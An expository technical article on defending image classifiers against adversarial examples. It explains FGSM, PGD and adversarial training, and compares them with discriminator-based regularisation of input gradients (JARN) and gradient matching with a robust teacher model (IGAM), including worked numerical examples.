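# Training classifiers for adversarial robustness with a discriminator on their input gradients, compared with adversarial training

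## Adversarial examples, input gradients and the two kinds of min-max training

Discriminator-based regularisation trains image classifiers to resist adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets wrong even though they differ too little from ordinary ones for a person to notice. The method works on the classifier's input gradients, the derivatives of its loss with respect to the pixels of an image. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish these gradients from reference samples, such as natural images or the gradients of a model that is already robust. Meanwhile, the classifier learns to produce gradients that the discriminator cannot distinguish from the reference samples. The standard defence, adversarial training, computes new adversarial examples throughout training and fits the classifier to them. It works, but it makes training take several times as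 much computation. Discriminator-based regularisation aims to provide some of the same protection with less computation.

### Adversarial examples and epsilon

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that an imperceptible, deliberately computed change to a test image could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. Many of the changed images also misled networks with different architectures or training data. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025), Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues still describe such attacks as a significant obstacle to practical use. They define an adversarial example as an input changed in a way that alters the classifier's label but not a human annotator's.

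A human annotator cannot check every perturbation during training, so in practice a limit on the perturbation's size replaces human judgement. An attacker may add to the image $x$ any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, size is the largest change to any one pixel value, so every value may change by up to $\epsilon$ at once. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, size is Euclidean length, so the attacker can concentrate the change on a few pixels or spread it over many. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual $\ell_\infty$ limit is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it is 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) uses both limits.

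Epsilons for different norms are not comparable, so a robustness figure is hard to interpret without its norm and epsilon. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an l2 length of about 1.74. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained CIFAR-10 models with an epsilon of 0.314 for l2 attacks and 4/255 for l-infinity attacks, half the usual l-infinity limit.

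Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain why such small changes matter. If the model computes $w \cdot x$, the attacker's best choice under an l-infinity limit of $\epsilon$ is $\delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$, which shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average magnitude of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the size of the image even when $\epsilon$ is fixed. Random noise doesn't do this because its effects on the output cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same attack to work.

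### From one gradient step to adversarial training

The trick is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It replaces the loss $L$ by its linear approximation at $x$ and takes the largest permitted step uphill:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the classifier's weights and $y$ is the true label. This attack is exact for logistic regression. Goodfellow and colleagues used it with an epsilon of 0.25 to raise a logistic regression model's error from 1.6% to 99% on the task of telling the digits 3 and 7 apart. In a deep network the loss surface is curved, so one long step in a direction computed at the start may miss the allowed perturbation with the highest loss.

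Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes several shorter steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the result back to the nearest image within epsilon of the original. If a pixel value is 120 and epsilon is 8, both in brightness levels, the permitted range is 112 to 128. PGD usually begins at a random point in that range, say 125. A forward and a backward pass give the gradient at the current image, and if it is positive for this pixel, a step of 2 raises the value to 127. If the next gradient is also positive, the value would reach 129, and the projection sets it to 128. All 3,072 values are updated this way at once. PGD20 repeats the step twenty times, while FGSM takes a single step of size epsilon from the original image. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized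 Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) prints the PGD step with a minus sign, but an attack needs a plus sign, because a minus would lower the loss.

Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the objective as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

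$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

For each batch, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and an ordinary weight update then lowers the loss on the perturbed images. The justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient at an inner maximum gives a descent direction for the whole problem. The theorem's conditions do not hold for networks with the usual ReLU units, or for maxima that PGD finds only approximately, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that PGD finds about the highest loss a gradient-based attack can find, though it does not rule out isolated points with higher loss.

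Their CIFAR-10 recipe uses seven PGD steps, so each weight update needs seven extra forward and backward passes. Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. The adversarially trained network reached 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under attack, was 56.1% against FGSM and 45.8% against PGD20, both at an epsilon of 8/255.

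A network's measured robust accuracy depends on the attack, so the attack has to be reported with it. Any single attack gives only an upper bound, because a stronger one may succeed where it failed. For this reason, it later became common to test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Accuracy also depends on the attacker's access to the network. When Mądry and colleagues computed seven-step PGD examples on an independently trained copy of the network, accuracy was 64.2%, compared with 50.0% when they computed them on the network itself.

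FGSM would make the inner step much faster, and Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with it, giving equal weight to the loss on clean and on perturbed images. On MNIST this cut the error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2%. But Mądry and colleagues found that at large epsilon a network trained on FGSM examples overfits to that narrow set and has no robustness against PGD. This gives reason to suspect that a network trained with any faster substitute for adversarial training may also resist only simple attacks like FGSM.

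Any robust classifier may have to lose some clean accuracy, however it is trained. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a classification task with one feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others that are each only weakly correlated with it. A classifier can combine the weak features and be right almost always, but a small perturbation can reverse them all at once. In this task, any classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The theorem covers only this artificial distribution, which photographs may or may not resemble.

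### The input gradient and its namesakes

Both attacks use the input gradient, $g = \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)$. It has one number for each pixel value, so it has the same shape as the image and can be displayed as one.

The Jacobian is a larger object. Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, define it as the matrix of derivatives of every class score with respect to every input, $J_{c,i} = \partial f_c / \partial x_i$, where the score $f_c$ is the network's output for class $c$ before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. For CIFAR-10 it has ten rows of 3,072 entries. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the chain rule connects the two:

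$$g = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, J_c$$

where $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$, $y_c$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and $J_c$ is the row for class $c$. The input gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. One backward pass yields it, while the exact Jacobian takes one pass per class, a thousand of them for ImageNet. The weights also shrink towards zero as the classifier grows sure of the right answer, so a tiny input gradient can sit on top of a large Jacobian. A small $g$ is no proof of stability, and it may be a sign of gradient masking, in which gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples still exist nearby.

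The gradient of a single class score is one row of the Jacobian, $J_c$, and does not depend on the label. Papers use all these names inconsistently, so the formula is a safer guide than the name. Chan and colleagues call $g$ the "Jacobian matrix", and their method, JARN, takes its name from that usage. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (2021) uses "saliency map" for the gradient of the predicted class's score, whereas *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) uses it for the gradient of the loss. Both refer to the same earlier work, *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019).

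### Training the gradient itself

Adversarial training uses the input gradient but never trains it. Once PGD has produced a perturbed image, the weight update treats that image as fixed data. To give the gradient some desired property, one needs the derivative of a function of $g$ with respect to the weights, and the technique for this is double backpropagation. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, trace it to Drucker and Le Cun in 1992 and write it with the cross-entropy loss as

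$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\|_2^2$$

with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. A forward pass gives the loss. A backward pass down to the pixels gives $g$, and the software keeps a record of the operations in that pass. The penalty follows from $g$. Another backward pass then runs through the penalty, and through the recorded operations, to the weights.

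A model with one weight shows how training can change a classifier's input gradient. With input $x$, score $wx$ and loss $\log(1+e^{-wx})$, the input gradient is $-w/(1+e^{wx})$. This depends on $w$, so one can differentiate it with respect to $w$ and adjust the weight to change it. Training this way involves no attack, so the extra computation does not grow with the number of attack steps. *Towards Robust Training of Neural Networks by Regularizing Adversarial Gradients* (2018), which uses the same order of passes with its own regulariser, claims for this reason to be far more efficient than most methods based on adversarial training.

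The penalty of Ross and Doshi-Velez only encourages the input gradient to be small. Making the gradient look like a natural image is harder because nobody can write down a formula for looking natural, but a discriminator can learn a substitute for one.

### The discriminator game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN, to produce artificial images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into a sample. A discriminator $D$ takes a sample and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. They train against each other on one value:

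$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Training alternates between $k$ gradient steps for the discriminator, which raise the value on a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones, and one step for the generator, which lowers it. "Generative Adversarial Nets" used $k = 1$ in its experiments. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator outputs $p_{\text{data}}(x) / (p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x))$, where $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$ are the densities of real and generated data. When the generator matches the data exactly, this output is one half everywhere and the value is $-\log 4$, about $-1.39$.

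The two networks are hard to keep in balance. Early in training, the discriminator can reject the generator's poor samples with near certainty, which makes $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ nearly flat and leaves the generator with hardly any gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore train the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same fixed point but gives a stronger gradient. Their convergence proof assumes direct updates to the generated distribution. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs notes that the proof does not apply to neural networks, because training updates their weights instead. A recent survey, *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), adds that alternating gradient steps can cycle or settle at points that are not guaranteed to be equilibria.

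Discriminator-based regularisation adapts the GAN game by putting the classifier in the generator's place and treating its input gradient as the generated sample. Both this method and adversarial training are called "adversarial", but their opponents do different things. In adversarial training, the opponent is a search procedure with no weights of its own. It starts afresh on each image and changes the input within epsilon to try to raise the classifier's loss. Training therefore minimises the quantity the defender cares about, since no permitted attack can succeed if the loss is small for every permitted perturbation. In the gradient game, the opponent is a network that keeps learning from batch to batch and doesn't perturb the input. Its objective depends only on how well it separates the classifier's gradients from the reference, not on whether any image is misclassified. A classifier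 could fool this discriminator completely and still have an adversarial example close to every test image, so any robustness has to come as a side effect.

### Image-like gradients in robust models

An observation by Tsipras and colleagues is the reason to expect such a side effect. They took ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, and displayed their input gradients as pictures, with no processing beyond scaling and clipping. The ordinary models' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained models followed edges and other visible features of the image, often clearly enough to recognise the object. Their explanation is that adversarial training forces a model to ignore small pixel changes that people also ignore, so it relies on features that people can see. They described the experiments as exploratory,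 and the evidence came only from looking at the pictures.

The effect does not depend on training with adversarial examples. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, looked for it under randomised smoothing, a defence that averages a network's predictions over many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added:

$$\hat{f}_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\,[f(x + \eta)]$$

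Smoothing guarantees that the prediction stays constant within a certain l2 distance of $x$. Kaur and colleagues smoothed an ImageNet network trained on images with Gaussian noise, then changed images step by step to raise the score of a chosen class, averaging the gradient over 20 noise samples at each step. The images came to resemble the chosen class, while the same procedure on an ordinary network produced something like added noise. This experiment followed class-score gradients over many steps, whereas Tsipras and colleagues displayed a single loss gradient. It supports the conjecture that robust classifiers in general have such gradients, but two kinds of defence are limited evidence for a general claim. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) found on CIFAR-10 that the resemblance grows with robustness up to an intermediate level and then declines.

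All of this concerns how robustness affects input gradients. Chan and colleagues asked the reverse, whether a classifier becomes robust if training directly rewards it for image-like input gradients. The same question is the title of a later paper, *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022).

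## Training input gradients to pass for natural images

Chan and colleagues built JARN, which adds to the usual cross-entropy loss an adversarial loss that falls when a discriminator labels the classifier's input gradients as training images. The method needs no data beyond the labelled training set. The discriminator isn't needed after training, so the classifier runs as fast as one trained in the ordinary way.

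### The classifier, the discriminator and the adaptor

Any image classifier that can be trained by gradient descent will do. Chan and colleagues used a small convolutional network for MNIST and a Wide-ResNet, a residual network with unusually many channels per layer, for CIFAR-10 and for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. (Anyone rebuilding the MNIST network should know that the paper gives its three convolutional layers a stride of 5. With ordinary padding that would shrink a 28-by-28 digit to a single position, so the authors may have meant a filter width of 5.)

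The discriminator is a smaller convolutional network that scores image-shaped inputs, like the discriminator in a GAN. Chan and colleagues gave it two convolutional layers for MNIST and five for the colour datasets. For CIFAR-10, the channel count doubles with each layer, from 32 to 512.

The adaptor sits between the classifier and the discriminator because raw gradients don't have the same kind of values as image pixels. Even when a robust model's gradient looks like an image to a person, its entries are positive and negative numbers around zero, usually tiny, and their distribution is very different from that of pixel brightness. A discriminator could tell gradients from images by this difference alone, without using shapes. It would soon score every gradient near zero, leaving the classifier with almost no training signal, a problem that also occurs early in GAN training.

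The adaptor of Chan and colleagues is a single 1×1 convolution followed by a tanh. At each pixel position $i$ it computes

$$u_i = \tanh(A g_i + b)$$

where $g_i$ holds the three colour values of the gradient at that position, $A$ is a 3×3 matrix and $b$ is a vector of three biases. The same twelve numbers serve every position. The adaptor can therefore rescale the gradient, flip its sign, mix its colour channels and squash the result to between −1 and 1, and the training images should have the same range, or the discriminator can again win on range alone. But a 1×1 convolution cannot carry anything from one position to another, so the adaptor cannot draw an edge that the gradient lacks. Any edges have to come from the classifier. This is a good reason to keep the adaptor small, since one with wide filters and several layers might learn to paint image-like texture by itself and leave the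 classifier's gradients much as they were.

### One training step

Write $D$ for the discriminator and $u$ for the whole adapted gradient. The two losses for an image $x$ with label $y$ are

$$L_{\text{cls}} = -\log p_y(x), \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = \log D(x) + \log\big(1 - D(u)\big)$$

where $p_y(x)$ is the classifier's predicted probability for the true label. A training step then runs as follows.

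1. Draw a batch of labelled images and add independent uniform noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ to every pixel value. The noisy image replaces the original for the rest of the step.
2. Run the classifier on the noisy image and compute $L_{\text{cls}}$.
3. Backpropagate $L_{\text{cls}}$ to the pixels to get $g$, keeping a record of the operations.
4. Pass $g$ through the adaptor to get $u$.
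5. Run the discriminator on $x$ and, separately, on $u$, and compute $L_{\text{adv}}$.
6. Update the classifier's weights $\theta$, the adaptor's weights $\psi$ and the discriminator's weights $\phi$:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big(L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda L_{\text{adv}}\big)$$

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\,\nabla_\psi L_{\text{adv}}$$

$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \gamma\,\nabla_\phi L_{\text{adv}}$$

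The classifier minimises the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times the adversarial loss, the adaptor minimises the adversarial loss alone, and the discriminator maximises it. The learning rates are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The term $\log D(x)$ does not depend on $\theta$ or $\psi$, so it trains only the discriminator. The pseudocode updates all three networks at every step. In the experiments, however, Chan and colleagues updated the discriminator less often and used JARN only for the last quarter of training.

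Chan and colleagues add the noise by analogy with the random input of a GAN's generator, but the analogy is loose because the generator has no other source of variety, whereas each training image already gives the classifier a different gradient. Noise is also a form of data augmentation and can change robustness by itself, so a fair test of JARN needs a baseline trained with the same noise, which they included. Epsilon enters the method only through the width of the noise, although they write elsewhere that JARN by itself does not have epsilon as a training parameter.

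JARN's pseudocode uses the original form of the GAN generator loss, which Goodfellow and colleagues replaced because it goes flat when the discriminator is confident. If the discriminator gives an input gradient a score of 0.01, its final sigmoid multiplies the training signal to the adaptor and classifier by 0.01, compared with 0.99 under the replacement, $-\log D(u)$. This makes it even more important to keep the discriminator from becoming much stronger than the adaptor and classifier.

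Deep learning software usually averages the loss over the batch, which shrinks the input gradients in step 3. In a batch of 128 images, the gradient for each image is 128 times smaller than the gradient of that image's own loss. The adaptor could in principle learn to undo this factor, but with weights of ordinary size it would start out producing a nearly blank picture. Taking the gradient of the summed loss avoids the problem.

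### From the discriminator to the classifier's weights

The adaptor and discriminator train by ordinary backpropagation. The classifier's update needs double backpropagation, because $L_{\text{adv}}$ depends on $\theta$ only through $g$. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}} = \left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\!\top} q, \qquad q = \nabla_g L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial^2 L_{\text{cls}}}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}$$

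The vector $q$ has one entry per pixel value, computed by backpropagating from the discriminator through the adaptor, which indicates how the corresponding entry of the gradient should change. The matrix $\partial g/\partial\theta$ is a mixed second derivative with respect to the pixels and the weights. For CIFAR-10 it has 3,072 rows and a column for every weight in the classifier, far too many to compute one by one. Training needs only the product of this matrix with $q$, which equals the gradient of the scalar $q \cdot g$ with respect to the weights, with $q$ held fixed. This scalar is the slope of the classification loss along the direction $q$ in pixel space. The adversarial term therefore trains the classifier to lower the slope of the loss along a direction that is recomputed for each image using the discriminator and adaptor.

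Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, derived general rules for this calculation. They apply to any penalty that is a function of the input gradient, provided the function is differentiable almost everywhere and not locally constant. JARN's adversarial loss qualifies, with the adaptor and discriminator together forming the function. Etmann treats the forward pass and the backward pass to the pixels as one network of twice the depth, all of which backpropagation must cross. For a classifier with $L$ layers, ordinary training needs $2L - 1$ of the large matrix or convolution operations that take most of the time, while training on a function of the loss gradient needs $4L - 1$. With ten layers, that is 39 operations instead of 19. Chan and colleagues correctly describe JARN's extra work as one additional backpropagation through the classifier and the discriminator, but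 this backpropagation crosses the classifier twice.

What the mixed derivative asks of the activation functions is easiest to see in a network with a single hidden unit. Let the score be $s = v\,\varphi(wx)$, where $\varphi$ is the activation function, and let the loss be $\ell(s)$. The input gradient is

$$g = \ell'(s)\, v\, \varphi'(wx)\, w$$

and its derivative with respect to the weight $w$ is

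$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial w} = \ell'(s)\,v\,\varphi'(wx) \;+\; \ell'(s)\,v\,\varphi''(wx)\,wx \;+\; \ell''(s)\,v^2\,\varphi'(wx)^2\,wx$$

The $\varphi''$ term depends on the curvature of the activation. A ReLU is piecewise linear, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, and this term vanishes. The other two terms remain whenever the unit is active, one because $w$ appears in the gradient itself and the other because the loss is curved. A ReLU classifier can therefore learn from the discriminator, and Etmann shows that the same holds for deep networks, because the penalty is not locally constant in the weights. However, a small change to a hidden bias in a ReLU network does not change the Jacobian, so the biases receive a signal only through the predicted probabilities.

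The kinks still matter because when a change in the weights pushes a unit across its kink, the input gradient jumps, and so does the adversarial loss. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch smooths out these jumps, and illustrates this with a small network fitted to a sine curve. Rowan (2025), in *On the failure of ReLU activation for physics-informed machine learning*, found a case where the kinks make training fail. He trained networks with one hidden layer of 50 units to solve a simple differential equation, using a loss that contains the derivative of the network's output with respect to its input, so the weight update needs the same mixed derivative as JARN. The tanh network learned the solution but the ReLU network did not, even though it could represent the solution well when he fitted it directly. When he started the ReLU network at the right answer, the updates moved it away.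 This happened because the exact derivative of the averaged loss includes a spike at each kink, and PyTorch's automatic differentiation leaves the spikes out. When he replaced the ReLU with its square, which has no jump in its slope, the network performed as well as the tanh network.

JARN also averages a function of $g$, over images and over noise, so in principle its updates omit the same contribution. It is unclear whether the omission is large enough to matter in an image classifier. Rowan's problem has a one-dimensional input, and Wide-ResNets, which normally use ReLU units, did train under JARN. A smooth activation such as softplus or swish removes the doubt with little downside. To measure the error in a ReLU network, one can move a single weight slightly up and down, recompute $L_{\text{adv}}$ on a large fixed batch, and compare the change with the derivative the software computes.

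The software also has to differentiate through the backward pass, which it does not do by default. In PyTorch, the call that computes $g$ needs the option `create_graph=True`; in TensorFlow, one gradient tape has to be nested inside another. Without this, the adaptor receives $g$ as a constant, and PyTorch usually stops with an error at the weight update. Setting `retain_graph=True`, the fix suggested in the error message, removes the error but still leaves $g$ a constant. The adaptor and discriminator then keep training and the loss curves look plausible, but the classifier learns nothing from the discriminator. Computing $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}$ by itself once and checking that it is not zero catches this mistake.

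### A step worked by hand

A classifier with two pixels and two weights is small enough to follow all the way through. Let its score be $w \cdot x$ with $w = (0.4, -0.6)$, and let the image, noise included, be $x = (1.0, 0.5)$ with label $+1$. The score is 0.1 and the logistic loss $\log(1 + e^{-0.1})$ is 0.644. The input gradient is

$$g = -a\,w, \qquad a = \frac{1}{1+e^{0.1}} = 0.475$$

which comes to $(-0.190,\ 0.285)$. As always with a loss gradient, it points towards a worse prediction, and so it resembles a photographic negative of the pattern the classifier looks for.

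Let the adaptor be $\tanh(-2g)$. Its negative weight turns the negative back into a positive and gives $u = (0.363, -0.515)$. Let the discriminator be $D(u) = \sigma(u_1 + u_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, so that brighter pictures count as more natural. The image has a total brightness of 1.5 and scores 0.818. The adapted gradient has a total of −0.153 and scores 0.462. The adversarial loss is

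$$L_{\text{adv}} = \log 0.818 + \log(1 - 0.462) = -0.821$$

The derivative of $L_{\text{adv}}$ with respect to each entry of $u$ is $-0.462$. The slope of the adaptor at each entry is $-2(1 - u_i^2)$, or $-1.737$ and $-1.469$. Multiplying these gives the derivative with respect to the raw gradient, $q = (0.802,\ 0.678)$. Both entries are positive, so lowering both entries of the raw gradient reduces the adversarial loss. Because the adaptor flips the sign, this makes the picture brighter.

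For this classifier the mixed derivative has two parts, since there is no hidden activation to contribute a third:

$$\nabla_w L_{\text{adv}} = -a\,q + a(1-a)(q \cdot w)\,x$$

The part $-aq$ is $(-0.381, -0.322)$. The part due to the curvature of the loss is much smaller, $(-0.021, -0.011)$. Their sum is $(-0.403, -0.333)$. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so the discriminator's signal raises both weights. The classification loss has gradient $-a\,x = (-0.475, -0.238)$, so it also raises both. With $\lambda = 1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move from $(0.4, -0.6)$ to about $(0.488, -0.543)$.

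With the new weights and an unchanged adaptor and discriminator, the discriminator's score for the gradient rises from 0.462 to 0.490, the adversarial loss falls from −0.821 to −0.875, and the classification loss falls from 0.644 to 0.591. Both losses fall in this example, but in a real network a step that lowers one will often raise the other, and $\lambda$ then sets the trade-off between them.

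The other two updates use the same starting values. At a learning rate of 0.1, the adaptor's weight moves only from −2 to −1.998, because making it less negative brightens one pixel and darkens the other by almost as much. The discriminator's weights go from $(1, 1)$ to about $(1.001, 1.033)$. Nearly all of this change is in the weight for the second pixel, because the image (0.5) and the adapted gradient (−0.515) differ most there. The second pixel will therefore matter slightly more in the classifier's next step.

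### What the discriminator never checks

JARN aims to make each gradient resemble the image it came from, but nothing in the loss requires this. The discriminator scores one picture at a time and is never given an image together with its gradient. If the gradient for a photograph of a cat looked like a photograph of a truck, and the truck's gradient looked like the cat, the adversarial loss would be the same as if each gradient matched its own image. *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (2017) makes this point about networks that translate images, for example from horses to zebras. With enough capacity, such a network can map its inputs to any permutation of the target images and achieve the same adversarial loss. That paper adds a loss that requires the original image to be recoverable from the translated one, but JARN has no such term. Chan and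 colleagues support their loss with a theorem that it is at an optimum when every gradient reproduces its own image, but the proof needs only that the distributions of gradients and images are equal.

They note that JARN uses each image and its gradient in the same training step, and suggest that this pairing makes training more stable than in an ordinary GAN. That may be so, but having both in the same batch does not let the discriminator compare them.

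In practice, the gradients of their CIFAR-10 models did look more like the images they came from than those of a standard model did. This is probably because a convolutional network computes the gradient from the image's own activations, position by position. An edge in the image therefore tends to leave a trace at the same place in the gradient, and it is easier for training to strengthen existing traces than to produce a different picture. If so, the resemblance is a by-product of the architecture and could be weaker in a network built differently. Giving each gradient its own target would require the resemblance directly. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* (Ganz, Kawar and Elad, 2022) does this with a loss based on the cosine of the angle between the gradient and a target direction for that image and class.

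The discriminator also cannot detect the overall size of the raw gradient, because the adaptor rescales it first. If the gradient in the worked example were ten times larger, $(-1.90,\ 2.85)$, and the adaptor's weight ten times smaller, −0.2, the adapted gradient would still be $(0.363, -0.515)$. The discriminator's output would therefore still be 0.462, and the adversarial loss would still be −0.821. But an attacker could raise the classifier's loss much more with the larger gradient. In the linear approximation behind FGSM, the best perturbation raises the loss by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 0.048 for the original gradient and 0.475 for the larger one.

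Adversarial training, by contrast, does control this quantity. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives that training against l-infinity attacks amounts to a penalty on this sum, the l1 norm of the input gradient, and its experiments confirm that the average norm goes down. The penalty also explains why these gradients look sparse, since l1 penalties tend to push small entries to zero. This fits what Chan and colleagues noticed in their own images, where the adversarially trained model's gradients were concentrated in small regions around the object, while JARN's spread over much more of the image, as one would expect from a classifier whose discriminator compares its gradients with full photographs.

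Gradient size does matter indirectly, when it varies from one image to another. A classifier that gives the true label a probability of 0.99 on one image and 0.5 on another will tend to have a gradient around fifty times smaller on the first. The adaptor applies the same weights to both, so if it scales the larger gradient to the range of an image, the smaller one becomes nearly uniform and the discriminator can easily reject it. The adversarial loss can therefore discourage the classifier from growing more certain on easy images, but it does not penalize gradients for being large on every image.

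## Matching the input gradients of a robust teacher model

Photographs are an awkward reference for gradients because their values have a different range, which is why JARN needs an adaptor, and because they can't be used to judge how large a gradient should be. *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) replaces them with the input gradients of a classifier that is already robust, called the teacher. In its method, input gradient adversarial matching (IGAM), a second classifier, the student, learns to produce input gradients that a discriminator cannot distinguish from the teacher's. The student trains only on clean images, but the teacher became robust through adversarial training, so IGAM still requires that computation at an earlier stage.

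Earlier ways of reusing a robust model copied its weights, so the new model had to have the same architecture. An input gradient has the same dimensions as the image no matter which network produced it, so a small teacher can train a large student with a different architecture.

### Refitting the teacher

The teacher has usually learned a different task, and it can't produce a loss gradient for the new task until it has outputs for the new classes. Chan and colleagues therefore replaced the layer that produces the class scores and trained the new layer on clean images of the new task for 5 to 10 epochs. They kept the lower layers frozen, since ordinary training might have destroyed the features that made the teacher robust. After this training, they froze the new layer too.

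Write $z(x)$ for the output of the frozen layers and $Wz + c$ for the new class scores. With cross-entropy loss, the teacher's input gradient is

$$g_t = \left(\frac{\partial z}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} W^\top (p - y)$$

where $p$ and $y$ are the predicted probabilities and the label, written as vectors. Every teacher gradient is thus a mixture of the gradients of the frozen features, and the new layer only sets the proportions. If none of those features responds to a pattern that matters in the new task, the teacher's gradient won't show it either.

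### The three-part loss

In the second phase, teacher and student compute their classification losses on the same clean images and backpropagate them to the pixels, giving $g_t$ and $g_s$. The student minimises

$$L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}}\big[\log D(g_t) + \log(1 - D(g_s))\big] + \lambda_{\text{diff}}\,\|g_s - g_t\|_2^2$$

while the discriminator $D$ maximises the expression in square brackets. The frozen teacher makes $g_t$ a constant. The student's update needs double backpropagation, as in JARN. IGAM has no adaptor because both of the discriminator's inputs are already gradients. The discriminator can therefore detect a student whose gradients are too large, which JARN's adaptor would hide.

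The classification loss is the only term that directly trains the student to classify correctly. The other two terms depend on input gradients, and a student could match the teacher's gradients on the training images while its classification loss on them stayed high. The classification loss also allows the student to become more accurate than its teacher, since all of the student's weights can be trained on the new task.

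The squared difference compares the student's and teacher's gradients on the same image, which the discriminator, as in JARN, does not do. But it favours blurred, shrunken gradients wherever the student is unsure. Suppose that at one pixel the teacher's gradient is +1 on half the images and −1 on the other half, and the student cannot predict which. Guessing +1 or −1 at random gives an average squared error of 2, while always answering 0 gives an error of 1. The discriminator term works against this because a gradient that is zero where the teacher's never is would be easy to detect. It can also pick up patterns across neighbouring pixels, such as edges, which the squared difference ignores because it adds up errors one pixel at a time. In the CIFAR-100 experiments of Chan and colleagues, removing the discriminator term lowered robust accuracy more than removing the squared difference did.

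The theoretical argument that robustness transfers is weaker. It starts from an inequality in "On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability", which gives an upper bound on a network's robustness that depends on how well its gradient aligns with the image. Matching the teacher's gradients should give the student a similar upper bound, but a student with a high upper bound can still lack robustness.

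### Teachers and students with different image sizes

The teacher may need images of a different size from those of the new task. An affine map converts each image $x$ into an input $x'$ for the teacher, and the chain rule carries the teacher's gradient back to the original pixels:

$$x' = Ax + b, \qquad g_t = A^\top\, \nabla_{x'} L$$

The gradient $g_t$ then has the same shape as the student's, whatever the size of $x'$.

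For resizing, $A$ contains interpolation weights. For example, to shrink a 64×64 image to 32×32, average pooling replaces each 2×2 block with its mean, and $A^\top$ gives each of the four pixels a quarter of the gradient for that mean. For padding, $A$ is an identity matrix with added rows of zeros that form a blank frame around the image. $A^\top$ then discards the gradient at the frame and leaves the gradient at the image pixels unchanged. Chan and colleagues also tried a learned enlargement, a small convolutional layer trained together with the teacher's last layer, but it transferred less robustness against long PGD attacks than plain resizing or padding, possibly because the layer had trained only on clean images.

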